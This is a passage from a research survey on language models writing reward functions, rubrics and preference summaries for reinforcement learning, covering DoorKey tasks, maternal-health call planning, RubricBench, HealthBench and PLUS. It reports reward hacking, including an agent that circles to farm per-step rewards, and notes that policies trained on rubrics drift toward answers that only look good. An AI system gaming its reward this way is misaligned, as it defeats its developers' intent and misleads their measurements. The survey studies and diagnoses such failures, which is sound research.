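In one case of flooding on DoorKey-8×8, the program gave the agent a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time.

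The reason is that if reaching the goal is worth at most 1, fifty steps forward earn at least as much. An agent that reaches the goal in 30 steps, 20 of them forward, earns 20 × 0.02 + 1 = 1.40. An agent that circles for 300 steps, 200 of them forward, earns 200 × 0.02 = 4.00. Discounting narrows the gap but doesn't close it. With the discount of 0.99 that Wang and colleagues used, and forward steps spread evenly, the first agent's total is about 1.09 and the second's about 1.27. The circling agent also receives reward from the first step, whereas the other has to reach the goal by chance before it learns that the goal is worth anything.

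If the program had given a reward of 0.002 per step, reaching the goal would have yielded a total of 1.04 before discounting, compared with 0.40 for not reaching it. The model has to make up this per-step reward, as with the hundredth of a point per word in the slime example.

To repair such programs, Wang and colleagues trained the agent for 500 episodes and ran automatic checks. If the average reward was above 0.5 but the agent succeeded less than 20% of the time, the model received a warning about possible reward hacking. The model then revised the program up to three times before the full training of 3,000 episodes. In one run, the first program gave a reward of 0.01 for every step the agent held the key, and the agent succeeded in 29% of trial episodes. The model removed that bonus and made other changes over three revisions, and the final agent succeeded 99% of the time.

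The table gives average success rates over ten runs.

| Task | No added reward | First program | After revision | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

The 58.3% for DoorKey-8×8 is an average across runs with a standard deviation of 47.3 points, which reflects the large differences between programs mentioned earlier. In LavaGap, where the agent has to get past lava to a goal, the generated code made performance worse. The agent scored 64.4% with no help and 38.2% with the first program, and the revised programs didn't make up the difference.

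### How much the revisions helped

Much of the improvement from 58.3% to 97.6% apparently came from general advice that the model could have had from the start, so it is weaker evidence than it looks for revising a reward after watching it fail. The revising model's prompt included a list of common mistakes, which the model writing the first programs did not have. When Wang and colleagues removed both the list and the warnings about the particular program, leaving only the results of the trial runs, success fell to 68.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Restoring only the list raised it to 87.6% and 70.7%.

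Wang and colleagues ran a stricter experiment with three models. Each model wrote the first program and its revisions from the same prompt, which included warnings about common mistakes and full documentation of the environment.

| Model | Task | First program | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
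| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for six comparisons, but this is weak evidence that revision does nothing, because the experiment was small. With Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, four of the ten runs improved and six stayed the same. When only four runs change, the lowest possible p-value for this test is 2/2⁴ = 0.125. Multiplying by six gives 0.75, the figure Wang and colleagues report, so the test could not have detected an effect there.

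In the stricter experiment, which gave the model full documentation, none of the first or final programs used an invalid action or an undocumented field. The misunderstandings in the earlier audit therefore came largely from what the model had been told.

The checks could also mislead the model. Two of the other tasks, which involve simulated runners, have no criterion for success, so the software always recorded a success rate of zero. The average reward was around 2,000, and this combination triggered the warning about reward hacking in every round, so the model kept removing parts of the reward that worked.

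### Newer systems

Several systems from 2026 are designed to make the search more efficient. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) splits a task into short subtasks, because a single program for a long task tends to get complicated. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that Eureka repeats work because it has no way to handle uncertainty about parts of a reward. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges the candidate programs in a tree and explores the promising branches. *ROOT* (2026) and *R^2E* (2026) also belong to this line of work.

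In *MLREF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep a pool of reusable reward components instead of rewriting whole programs, and return to the previous pool when a round goes badly. They reran Eureka and RF-Agent with a 2026 model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 17 tasks. MLREF had the best average on both groups of tasks, by 25.2% for the group they call locomotion and 6.6% for manipulation. But it came first on only six tasks, and the ranking varied widely between tasks. On the kettle task, Eureka succeeded 44% of the time, RF-Agent 100% and MLREF 90%. On picking up an object and putting it in a bucket, the figures were 71%, 18% and 48%.

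A better language model helps a lot. When Liu and colleagues used the older GPT-4o in MLREF, success at opening a bottle fell from 99% to 4%. But the search is still erratic. On one catching task, Eureka's best program came in the first round, and the later ones were much worse. Simplified versions of MLREF also often picked programs that did well in short trial runs but worse in full training.

MLREF also changes how the reward's components are weighted, using both the language model's judgment and each component's correlation with the task score during training. The more a system relies on that correlation, the more its reward depends on the score and the less it depends on the language model's interpretation of the instruction.

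### Who gets a call from a health worker

*A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies a case where the translation would determine who gets help, rather than how well a robot moves. ARMMAN, a nonprofit in India, sends automated calls with health advice to pregnant women and new mothers. Health workers also phone some of the women to keep them listening, but there are too few workers to phone everyone. A planning program chooses whom the workers phone. It classifies each woman's state as good or bad, based roughly on whether she is engaged with ARMMAN's service, and normally receives a reward of 1 for each woman in a good state.

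Priorities change, and the staff would like to state new ones in words. Behari and colleagues had Google's Gemini Pro turn commands about particular groups into reward code that uses details such as age, income and education. They simulated the calls using anonymized data from ARMMAN. Because new priorities don't come with a ready-made score, the search relied on Gemini to pick the program that seemed to fit the command best, based on a summary of how the good outcomes were distributed across groups. The researchers used a true score only in the final test, and report results close to those of rewards designed by people.

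Commands that name two groups are harder. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, show that even the word "and" has two natural translations. If the staff ask to prioritize older women and women with low incomes, a program can multiply the two conditions or add them. These are the rewards for a woman in a good state:

| Woman | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Older, low income | 1 | 2 |
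| Older, higher income | 0 | 1 |
| Younger, low income | 0 | 1 |
| Younger, higher income | 0 | 0 |

The first program assigns zero reward to a young woman with a low income, even though the staff named her group. Both programs assign zero reward to a younger woman with a higher income, so calling her never increases the planner's reward. This excludes her from calls, although the staff asked only for some women to have priority.

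When Verma and colleagues tested a slightly modified version of the earlier system, its choices between two named groups were hard to predict. It sometimes strongly favored one group, and sometimes picked a program when another candidate would have been better for both. In some cases, its choice left one of the named groups worse off than before. Groups that nobody had mentioned could also lose, and the person who gave the command might never find out. For example, after a command to prioritize low incomes, women with low incomes did better but highly educated women did worse, because income and education are related.

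Their remedy is to have the language model write the candidates but not choose between them. A separate component scores each program for each part of the command, and the user picks the rule that combines the scores, so the language model no longer makes the trade-off out of sight. Suppose one program scores 9 for low-income women and 2 for older women, and another scores 5 for both. Adding favors the first program, 11 to 10. Multiplying favors the second, 25 to 18, and so does comparing only the lower scores, 5 to 2. Users can also ask the system not to change the distribution across education levels, but they have to think of education themselves.

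### The task score is a stand-in too

All of these experiments also depend on a definition of success that someone had to write, and it can differ from the task description. Eureka's kettle task is described as pouring water from a kettle into a bucket, but the score counts a success whenever the spout is within 0.05 units of the bucket, even if the kettle is empty. One of the door tasks is officially described as closing an open door, but the score requires the door handles to be more than 0.5 units apart, as they presumably are when the door is open. The search would therefore discard a reward program that followed the description and trained the robot to close the door.

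In the maternal-health simulations, the default reward counts women who stay engaged with the program. The program is meant to prevent deaths and illness, but a woman may listen to every call and still be unable to reach a clinic.

A high score in a simulator therefore shows that a language model can write a good reward for a goal that someone has already reduced to a formula. The students who preferred the slower humanoid were judging something that the formula for running left out. A parent's question about slime has no simulator or formula, and the closest equivalent to an expert's reward is a list of criteria a person has written for that question.

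## Comparisons with rubrics written by people

Researchers can test a translation without a simulator by having a person and a language model write criteria for the same request, then checking whether a judge reaches the same verdicts with both lists. The results matter for training because several methods now turn a model's criteria into a reward.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

For a prompt x, the translator writes criteria c₁ to c_K and gives each one a weight w. A judge reads an answer y and marks every criterion, with s = 1 if the answer meets it and s = 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the weighted sum of the marks, usually divided by the total weight:

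r(x, y) = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

With positive weights, the division keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so a prompt with fifteen criteria has the same maximum reward as a prompt with five.

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trace the method to Constitutional AI, which dates from 2022 and applies one fixed list of written principles to every prompt. OpenAI's rule-based rewards followed in 2024, with plain-language rules that developers can combine directly into a reward, for example to make a model safer. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, class them as atomic rubrics, in which each criterion is a minimal yes-or-no statement. A list that covers every prompt can include general criteria such as honesty or safety, but not details specific to one prompt,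 such as the right dose for a particular patient.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the data company Scale AI had a language model write a separate list of criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. They gave the model a reference answer to each question, and it wrote seven or eight criteria on average, labeling each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The researchers weighted these labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively.

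One of their rubrics concerns a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives a dose of 780 units of bicarbonate, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3. An answer that applies the formula correctly and uses the patient's data, but recommends all 780 units, meets one essential and one important criterion, so it earns 1.7 / 5.3 = 0.32. With these weights, no single failure can reduce the reward to zero, even one that could harm the patient.

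Gunjal and colleagues give pitfalls a positive weight because they expect wording such as "avoids misinformation". The pitfall in this rubric instead describes a fault, that the answer doesn't mention the risks of correcting too fast. A judge that took this wording literally would add 0.9 points to the dangerous answer, raising its reward to 0.49.

Gunjal and colleagues call the formula explicit aggregation. They also tried implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. The judge can then treat a dangerous dose as decisive, but the rating no longer shows how much each criterion counted.

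Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and tested it on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. It scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than the same model trained on a judge's ratings without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the advantage was up to 7%. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise, worked worse than criteria written for each question.

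In a smaller experiment, they also trained on the physicians' own rubrics:

| Source of the reward | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model's rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

The model's rubrics did about as well as the physicians' when the model had a reference answer, which already contains much of an expert's judgment. Without one, they came out 2.8 points behind. Small differences in this table mean little, because what appears to be the same setup scored 35.9% here and 37.2% in another of the paper's experiments.

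### The same judge with three kinds of rubric

Training results depend on more than the rubric. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) isolated the rubric's effect in *RubricBench* by holding the judge and the answers fixed. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers from existing data sets, each with a human verdict on which answer is better. Nine annotators wrote the rubrics from the requests alone, so they couldn't tailor a criterion to a fault in one of the answers. Two annotators worked independently on each request, and a senior reviewer merged their lists and kept only the criteria they agreed on. Most rubrics had four to six yes-or-no questions. Some covered needs that the user hadn't stated, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

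Each judge then chose the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the request, and with the human rubric.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Gap between the two rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 |
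| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |

Judges' own rubrics usually helped them a little, but human rubrics helped far more, with a gap of about 27 points between the two for most judges. The gap is smallest for Gemini-3-Pro, but better models may not close it. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), the newer GPT-5.4 reached only 60.3% on the same test with its own rubrics.

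People also did badly with rubrics written by models. On a sample of 100 pairs, two human evaluators chose correctly 92% of the time with human rubrics and 61% of the time with Gemini's rubrics. Gemini chose correctly 83% and 54% of the time, respectively. The drop appears whether people or Gemini apply the rubrics, so most of it comes from the criteria.

Judges also make mistakes even when the criteria are good. In one case, the rubric required a real NFL quarterback and neither answer had one. The judge identified this problem, then picked the answer that met more of the other criteria, much as if it were using a weighted sum.

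### What the models left out and what they added

Zhang and colleagues also compared the lists item by item, using five methods to have a model write a rubric. The models' lists included between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. CheckEval, the method with the highest recall, starts from general criteria that people have chosen.

Between 54% and 76% of the models' criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. Zhang and colleagues call this share the hallucination rate, but a criterion can be sensible even if the annotators didn't think of it. Their matching is also strict, since two criteria match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same answers.

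A separate rating gives a better idea of how much the models invented. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored how necessary each criterion was to the request and put 17.9% of the models' criteria in the lowest class, for rules that are irrelevant to the request or contradict it. These are clear cases of over-inference. However, it put 10.1% of the human criteria in the same class, so either the annotators also invented requirements or the rater sometimes misjudged good criteria.

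More computation did not close the gap. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics for each request instead of four, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%. A criterion that the model leaves out once is probably missing from all 32 rubrics. Letting it revise its rubric didn't help either. By contrast, Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy rose from 75.4% with two randomly chosen human criteria to 85.3% with up to eight.

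### Requests that an answer shouldn't simply fulfill

In one RubricBench example, a user asks for generic Java code that converts SQL queries into queries for MongoDB, a different kind of database, and handles all cases. Handling all cases is unrealistic, and the human rubric requires the answer to say so, define which queries it supports, and provide code for those. The model's rubric requires the code to handle all cases. It also checks for a specific library and programming pattern that the user didn't ask for.

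The human-written rubric ranks an answer that acknowledges the problem and proposes a narrower converter above one that presents a partial converter as handling everything. The model's rubric reverses that ranking.

Another user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The rubric written by a person gives credit for asking for the rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so an answer that assumes 3% and calculates a figure scores higher.

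*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests for this kind of failure with tasks in which fixed evidence rules out certain claims. Across eleven rubric generators, 8% to 26% of rubrics scored an answer that went beyond the evidence higher than an honest one. This happened in none of the 45 cases where the rubric stuck to the evidence.

Model-written rubrics also work poorly for requests that a model should refuse. On the safety pairs in RubricBench, judges using models' rubrics were right only 25% to 39% of the time, compared with 89% to 95% for judges using human rubrics. In one example, a user asked for a graphic description of a real singer's headless body. The human rubric called for a short, respectful refusal, while the model's rubric called for detailed sensory description.

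*RUBAS* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to act safely, compared rubrics from three models with a version that people had revised. All the rubrics produced broadly similar scores, although the revised version was generally stricter. Revising a rubric is easier than writing one, but people who start from a draft may be less likely to notice what it omits.

### General criteria and clinical details

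Models do much better when the criteria can be general. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) introduced GER-Eval, a test in which five models from 2024 wrote criteria for whole tasks, such as summarizing news articles, instead of for single requests. In many cases, over 80% of a model's criteria corresponded to one that people had defined for the task, compared with fewer than half in RubricBench. Coherence occurs to nearly everyone who lists the qualities of a good summary, but few people would think of a detail as specific as the missing interest rate.

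Two models can name the same quality and still score it differently. Siro and colleagues found that models applied their own criteria fairly consistently but agreed much less with one another. The choice of model therefore affects the reward, even if the criteria look alike.

When models applied criteria that people had written, their agreement with human scores also varied by type of text. The correlation was 0.8 to 0.9 for conversations, around 0.5 for news summaries, and below 0.3 for summaries of biomedical papers.

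Medical questions need criteria that are specific and correct. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) had Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, write rubrics for HealthBench questions and compared them with rubrics written by physicians. Even with a low similarity threshold for a match, the model missed 56% of the physicians' criteria, and 56% of its own criteria matched none of theirs.

In one of these questions, a woman in labor at a small rural health post that can't perform surgery asks what to do if there are complications. The model's criteria cover the warning signs and the need for a transfer. The physicians also wanted her to know what to do in the meantime, such as raising her hips if the umbilical cord slips out first. They deducted points for suggesting maneuvers she could never perform on herself.

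The model's rubric for this question also has a basic scoring error. Five of its ten criteria describe good behavior, such as not downplaying the urgency, but carry negative points. The positive points add up to 17 and the negative points to −17, so if a judge applies the rubric literally, an answer that meets all ten criteria scores 0, the same as an answer that meets none. Mistakes like this may be why answers written by physicians averaged −0.035 under the model's rubrics but 0.366 under the physicians' rubrics.

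Dhole and Agichtein got better results by first showing the model examples of physicians' rubrics for similar questions. The share of missed criteria fell to 41%. The rank correlation between scores from the model's rubrics and scores from the physicians' rubrics rose from 0.43 to 0.55, which still leaves a lot of disagreement. The new rubrics were also more repetitive, so the same point could count twice.

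### How far the gap generalizes

Zhang and colleagues deliberately selected difficult pairs for RubricBench, so the 27 points don't measure how often a model's rubric fails in ordinary use. In many of the pairs, the worse answer is better formatted, more confident in tone or at least one and a half times as long. This is why two of the judges did worse than chance (50%) without a rubric. Selection can have a very large effect. On a subset of ImpossibleRubrics chosen as a stress test, the failure rate reached 98%, compared with at most 26% on the full set.

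But models' rubrics can also lower scores on less selective tests. Sun and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B on three broader benchmarks, where it averaged 87.0% without a rubric and 78.5% with its own. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B dropped from 57.0% to 50.6% on one of these benchmarks, RewardBench 2. None of the three has human rubrics, so the size of the gap between human and model rubrics on less selective pairs is unknown.

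There is also a case for using difficult pairs, because training pushes a policy toward answers that score well, including ones that only look good. The policy may therefore produce more and more pairs like those in RubricBench. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides evidence of this from training runs.

Another objection is that the human rubrics are only one reading of each request. The reviewer kept only what both annotators agreed on, so a good criterion that just one of them thought of would count as a hallucination if a model included it. It would help to know how many of one annotator's criteria a second annotator reproduces, since no model could reasonably be expected to do much better. Zhang and colleagues report agreement on matching criteria, but not on writing them.

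Experts' rubrics can be flawed too. The physicians' rubric for the woman in labor awards 7 points for telling her that light pressure may help if labor is prolonged, and deducts 10 points for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. A careful reader might distinguish the two criteria, but a judge that marks one criterion at a time may well apply both to the same sentence.

The human rubric is still plainly better in the database and interest rate examples. But recall and hallucination rates measure how closely a generated rubric matches the work of a particular group of annotators, and don't directly measure how well it captures what the user wanted.

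### Learning criteria from people's judgments

Sun and colleagues argue that models write poor rubrics because they describe good answers in general, whereas a useful criterion must separate two answers that are close in quality. Their system, Support Vector Rubrics (SVR), learns such criteria from about 36,600 human comparisons. For each pair, a language model proposes criteria that distinguish the better answer from the worse one. The system gathers roughly 1,000 criteria, learns a weight for each, and adds new ones for pairs it still gets wrong. For a new prompt, it selects six criteria before seeing any answers.

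With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, accuracy on RubricBench was 59.0% with the judge's own rubrics, 82.8% with SVR and 83.1% with human rubrics. SVR nearly matched the accuracy of the human rubrics without learning to reproduce the same verdicts. The two led to different verdicts on 307 of the 1,147 pairs, and each was right in about half of those cases.

In one of these cases, a user wanted a polite email saying that they had no partners yet and would follow up later. The human rubric rewarded completeness and picked a longer email full of things the user hadn't asked for, while SVR picked the short one. In another, a user asked for help polishing a personal statement. SVR ranked a neat list of suggestions above a revised statement because it had no criterion for whether the answer had done the task.

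The result also needs some caution because RubricBench took some of its pairs from HelpSteer3, the data set that SVR learned from. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping texts, but SVR may still have picked up the tastes of the people who labeled that data. Much of the improvement also depended on the learned weights, since accuracy fell to 64.3% when the researchers gave all six criteria equal weight. It is much harder for a person to tell whether a weight is wrong than to read the six criteria and object to one.

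*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies a similar idea to images, using far fewer human comparisons. For each pair of images, a model writes five rubrics that might explain why people preferred one. The system then checks whether each rubric leads to the same choice, revises those that fail, discards any that keep failing, and merges the rest into one. The method raised judges' agreement with human choices by 1.7 to 6.3 points. Training an image generator on the resulting verdicts raised its score on GenEval, a test of how well images match their prompts, from 0.66 to 0.80.

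A rubric can pass this check and still give the wrong reason for a choice, such as composition when someone chose an image for its colors. The same problem affects Inverse Constitutional AI, which infers written principles from people's comparisons of texts.

Asking people for their reasons can reduce the ambiguity. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, did this at the investment company Vanguard, for a model that rewrites search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their grades. The researchers condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria, such as whether the new query keeps the original intent. Before training, they checked the rubric's scores against expert grades they had set aside.

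They then trained the model on a mix of the rubric score and an automatic measure of search quality. Its search results improved by up to 6% on one measure and 6.7% on another, compared with training on a simple yes-or-no reward. Some of that gain probably came simply from the reward being graded. The experts also had little to write, because the task was narrow enough for four criteria. Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench.

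## Predicting later choices from preference summaries and inferred principles

Few people write criteria for a model, but many leave a record of which answers they picked. A language model acting as a translator can turn part of that record into text, such as a summary of one person's tastes or a list of principles for a whole group. Researchers then give the text to a reward model or judge and count how often it correctly predicts choices that the translator never saw. If the parent who asked about slime had made six choices between pairs of answers, the translator would read five of them, and the reward model or judge would use the resulting text to predict the sixth.

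Testing on held-out choices matters because a summary or principle can fit the choices it came from by accident. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, report a run in which DeepSeek v3.1 proposed principles to explain 520 human comparisons. When the selected principles applied, they pointed to the right answer 88% of the time on average for those comparisons, but only 59% for new ones. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Half of the principles applied to no more than about two of the 520 comparisons, so they had little chance to be wrong.

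### Training the summarizer on the reward model's accuracy

PLUS, short for Preference Learning Using Summarization, trains both the model that writes the summary and the reward model that reads it. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A small language model, the summarizer, reads a user's history c, usually two to four past choices, and writes a summary z with a limit of 50 or 100 words. The reward model then scores answers given z. If the user chose answer A over answer B, the loss is

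L = −log σ(r(A | z) − r(B | z)),

averaged over users, comparisons and sampled summaries. This is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, except that z allows the same answer to score differently for different people.

Training alternates between the two models. While the summarizer stays fixed, the reward model learns to predict choices from its summaries. Then the reward model stays fixed, and the summarizer trains by reinforcement learning, with log σ(r(A | z) − r(B | z)) as its reward at the end of each summary. This reward is −0.13 when the reward model, given the summary, scores the chosen answer two points above the other, and −1.31 when it scores the chosen answer one point below. The reward does not depend on whether the summary is true or whether the user would recognize it.

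Nam and colleagues first tested PLUS on simulated users. In the Pets data, half the users prefer to talk about cats and half about dogs. In UltraFeedback-P-2, each user cares about either helpfulness or honesty, and in P-4, each user cares about some subset of four qualities. The table gives accuracy on held-out choices with the smallest reward model.

| What the reward model knows about the user | Pets | P-2 | P-4 |
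|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.2% | 58.1% | 53.5% |
| Past choices, unsummarized | 100% | 59.6% | 57.2% |
| Summary, untrained summarizer | 96.2% | 59.9% | 56.9% |
| Summary, PLUS | 99.8% | 69.4% | 62.1% |
| The true preference, in words | 100% | 69.1% | 70.6% |

Nam and colleagues report gains of 11% to 77% over a reward model without user information. The lower figure is consistent with the relative gain on P-4 with a larger reward model. The upper figure refers to Pets, but an increase from 44.2% to 99.8% is a relative gain of 126%, or about 56 percentage points. Pets is an easy test because a model that can't tell cat people from dog people can only guess.

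Without feedback from prediction, the summarizer can miss what the user prefers. For one user in the Pets data, the untrained summarizer wrote that the user preferred short, factual information and tended to reject detailed anecdotes. The user actually preferred one animal over the other, so the summarizer had inferred too much from the style of a few answers. Other summaries mentioned playfulness and loyalty as good traits, but these fit both animals. After training, a typical summary named cats and excluded dogs.

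A stronger summarizer did not solve the problem. On P-2, a reward model trained on GPT-4o's summaries scored 59.3%, about ten points lower than the same reward model trained together with a much smaller summarizer. Training only the summarizer, with the reward model frozen, gave scores between 42% and 54% on the two UltraFeedback sets.

Nam and colleagues also tested the Pets models on users who liked rabbits or birds, which were not in the training data. PLUS still reached 94%, while a reward model given the raw choices fell from 100% to 73%. This is better evidence than the original Pets score, because a summarizer that had only learned to sort users into two known groups would have failed this test.

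### Real users are harder to predict

PRISM is a data set of conversations, many about values or controversial topics, between 1,500 people in 75 countries and about 20 language models. Nam and colleagues trained reward models on data from 1,000 of these people. They tested the models on new conversations with the same people and on conversations with 308 people who were not in the training data.

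| What the reward model knows about the user | New conversations | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Bradley–Terry) | 59.8% | 62.9% |
| Nothing, but it models how much users vary | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| Past choices, unsummarized | 60.1% | 60.6% |
| Summary, untrained summarizer | 61.3% | 62.3% |
| Summary, PLUS | 62.9% | 59.7% |
| The user's own ratings of what matters | 62.6% | 62.3% |

With about 1,000 test comparisons, each figure for new conversations has a standard error of about 1.5 points. PLUS's lead of 3.1 points over plain Bradley–Terry is therefore suggestive, and its lead of 1.6 points over untrained summaries could easily be due to chance. For new users, PLUS came last, behind both models that are given no information about the user. Nam and colleagues think those models did well by predicting what the majority prefers, and that the PRISM dataset is too small for such varied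 users.

PLUS summaries helped GPT-4o more than GPT-4.1 when the models had to guess which answer a user had chosen on a controversial topic. They raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 52% to 73% and GPT-4.1's from 69% to 72%. For new users, the summaries raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 66% to 72% but left GPT-4.1's unchanged at 74%.

So the summary helped a better judge less, which suggests that part of GPT-4o's gain came from tastes that most PRISM users share. Several of the published summaries describe someone who likes detailed, balanced answers that consider different views. A simple control would be to give GPT-4o another user's summary. If its accuracy rose just as much, the gain would be coming from these shared tastes.

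Nam and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the summaries when it wrote answers for the 308 new users. A reward model that had the users' own ratings of qualities such as safety and personalization judged these answers better than GPT-4o's default ones 72% of the time. However, a reward model with those ratings predicted new users' real choices only 62.3% of the time, and no user compared the answers. In one answer, about the appeal of cats, GPT-4o connected cats' autonomy to the user's own love of independence. A reward model given the information that the user values personalization may well favor this, but the user might find it strange.

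### From choices to a list of principles

PLUS gives each user a summary. *Inverse Constitutional AI*, by Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), compresses a whole set of comparisons into a short list of principles. It runs Constitutional AI in reverse, looking for at most n principles that let a language model reproduce as many of the original labels as possible. It has five steps:

1. A language model reads each comparison with its label and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
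2. An algorithm groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. The language model applies each remaining principle to every comparison and marks the first answer, the second answer or "not relevant". The algorithm counts how often these marks match the labels.
5. The algorithm drops principles that don't help, or that apply to less than 10% of the comparisons. It ranks the others by correct minus incorrect marks and keeps the top n.

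The last two steps matter most. When Findeis and colleagues removed them, performance fell on every data set they tried.

In their main test, Findeis and colleagues used AlpacaEval, a set of human comparisons of answers to instructions, with 65 comparisons for finding the principles and 65 for the test. On the original labels, GPT-4o did about as well with the principles as without them. This result is weak evidence about the principles' usefulness, because GPT-4o's own choices already matched most of the annotators' choices. They therefore reversed every label. GPT-4o then agreed with 27% of the labels without principles and 66% with principles.

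The principles clearly carried information that the model wouldn't have supplied itself, but they also lost some information. Reversing each of GPT-4o's default choices would have matched 73% of the reversed labels, seven points more than the principles did.

Findeis and colleagues also wrote principles for two groups of PRISM users, but these results should be treated with more caution. One group was known to like the model Mistral-7b, and the researchers selected 30 comparisons that Mistral had won. The resulting principles favored concise answers. There were too few comparisons to set any aside for testing, and because Mistral won all of them, any trait that set it apart would have fitted the data, whether or not the users cared about that trait.

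A list of principles also leaves open what to do when two of them conflict. Clifford and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the original method, tested two ways of applying each list, using three data sets and six language models. In one, a language model read the whole list and chose an answer. In the other, each principle counted as one vote and the majority won. The two procedures agreed on only 73% of comparisons. The language model predicted people's choices better, at 64.5% against 60.7%, but some of that accuracy may come from the model filling gaps in the list with its own preferences.

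When Clifford and colleagues filtered out weak principles early and had the model rewrite vague ones, the majority vote rose to 64.6%, close to the language model's 65.5%, and agreement between the two procedures rose to 78%. This helps anyone who wants to inspect the reward, because a person can check a count of votes.

### Finding the differences before looking at the choices

Inverse Constitutional AI tells the language model which answer was preferred before asking it for a reason, so the model can always produce a plausible one. *What's in My Human Feedback?*, by Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), avoids this by describing how the answers differ before using the preference labels.

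The method converts both answers in a comparison into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracts one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds its input from a few active features, then learns 32 features of these differences, with about four active for any pair. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and gives it a short name, such as "uses emojis". A second model applies the name to new pairs, and Movva and colleagues drop the names that don't match the feature. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, with length held constant.

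Across seven data sets, these few named features achieved, on average, 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance.

The names also exposed a fixable problem. In votes from LMArena, a public site where people compare chatbots, refusing the user's request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and in many of these pairs the other answer was unsafe. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 comparisons where this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. It picked the best answer in 46% of safety tests, compared with 9% for a model trained on the original labels, and the two did about equally well on other tests. Changing the data according to the feature's name changed the reward model in the expected direction, which is stronger evidence for the name than a correlation with votes.

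Movva and colleagues found that PRISM users generally preferred a neutral tone and disliked definitive opinions. This supports the suspicion about PLUS, because a summary describing a user as liking balanced answers would also fit many others in the dataset.

### A correct prediction with the wrong reason

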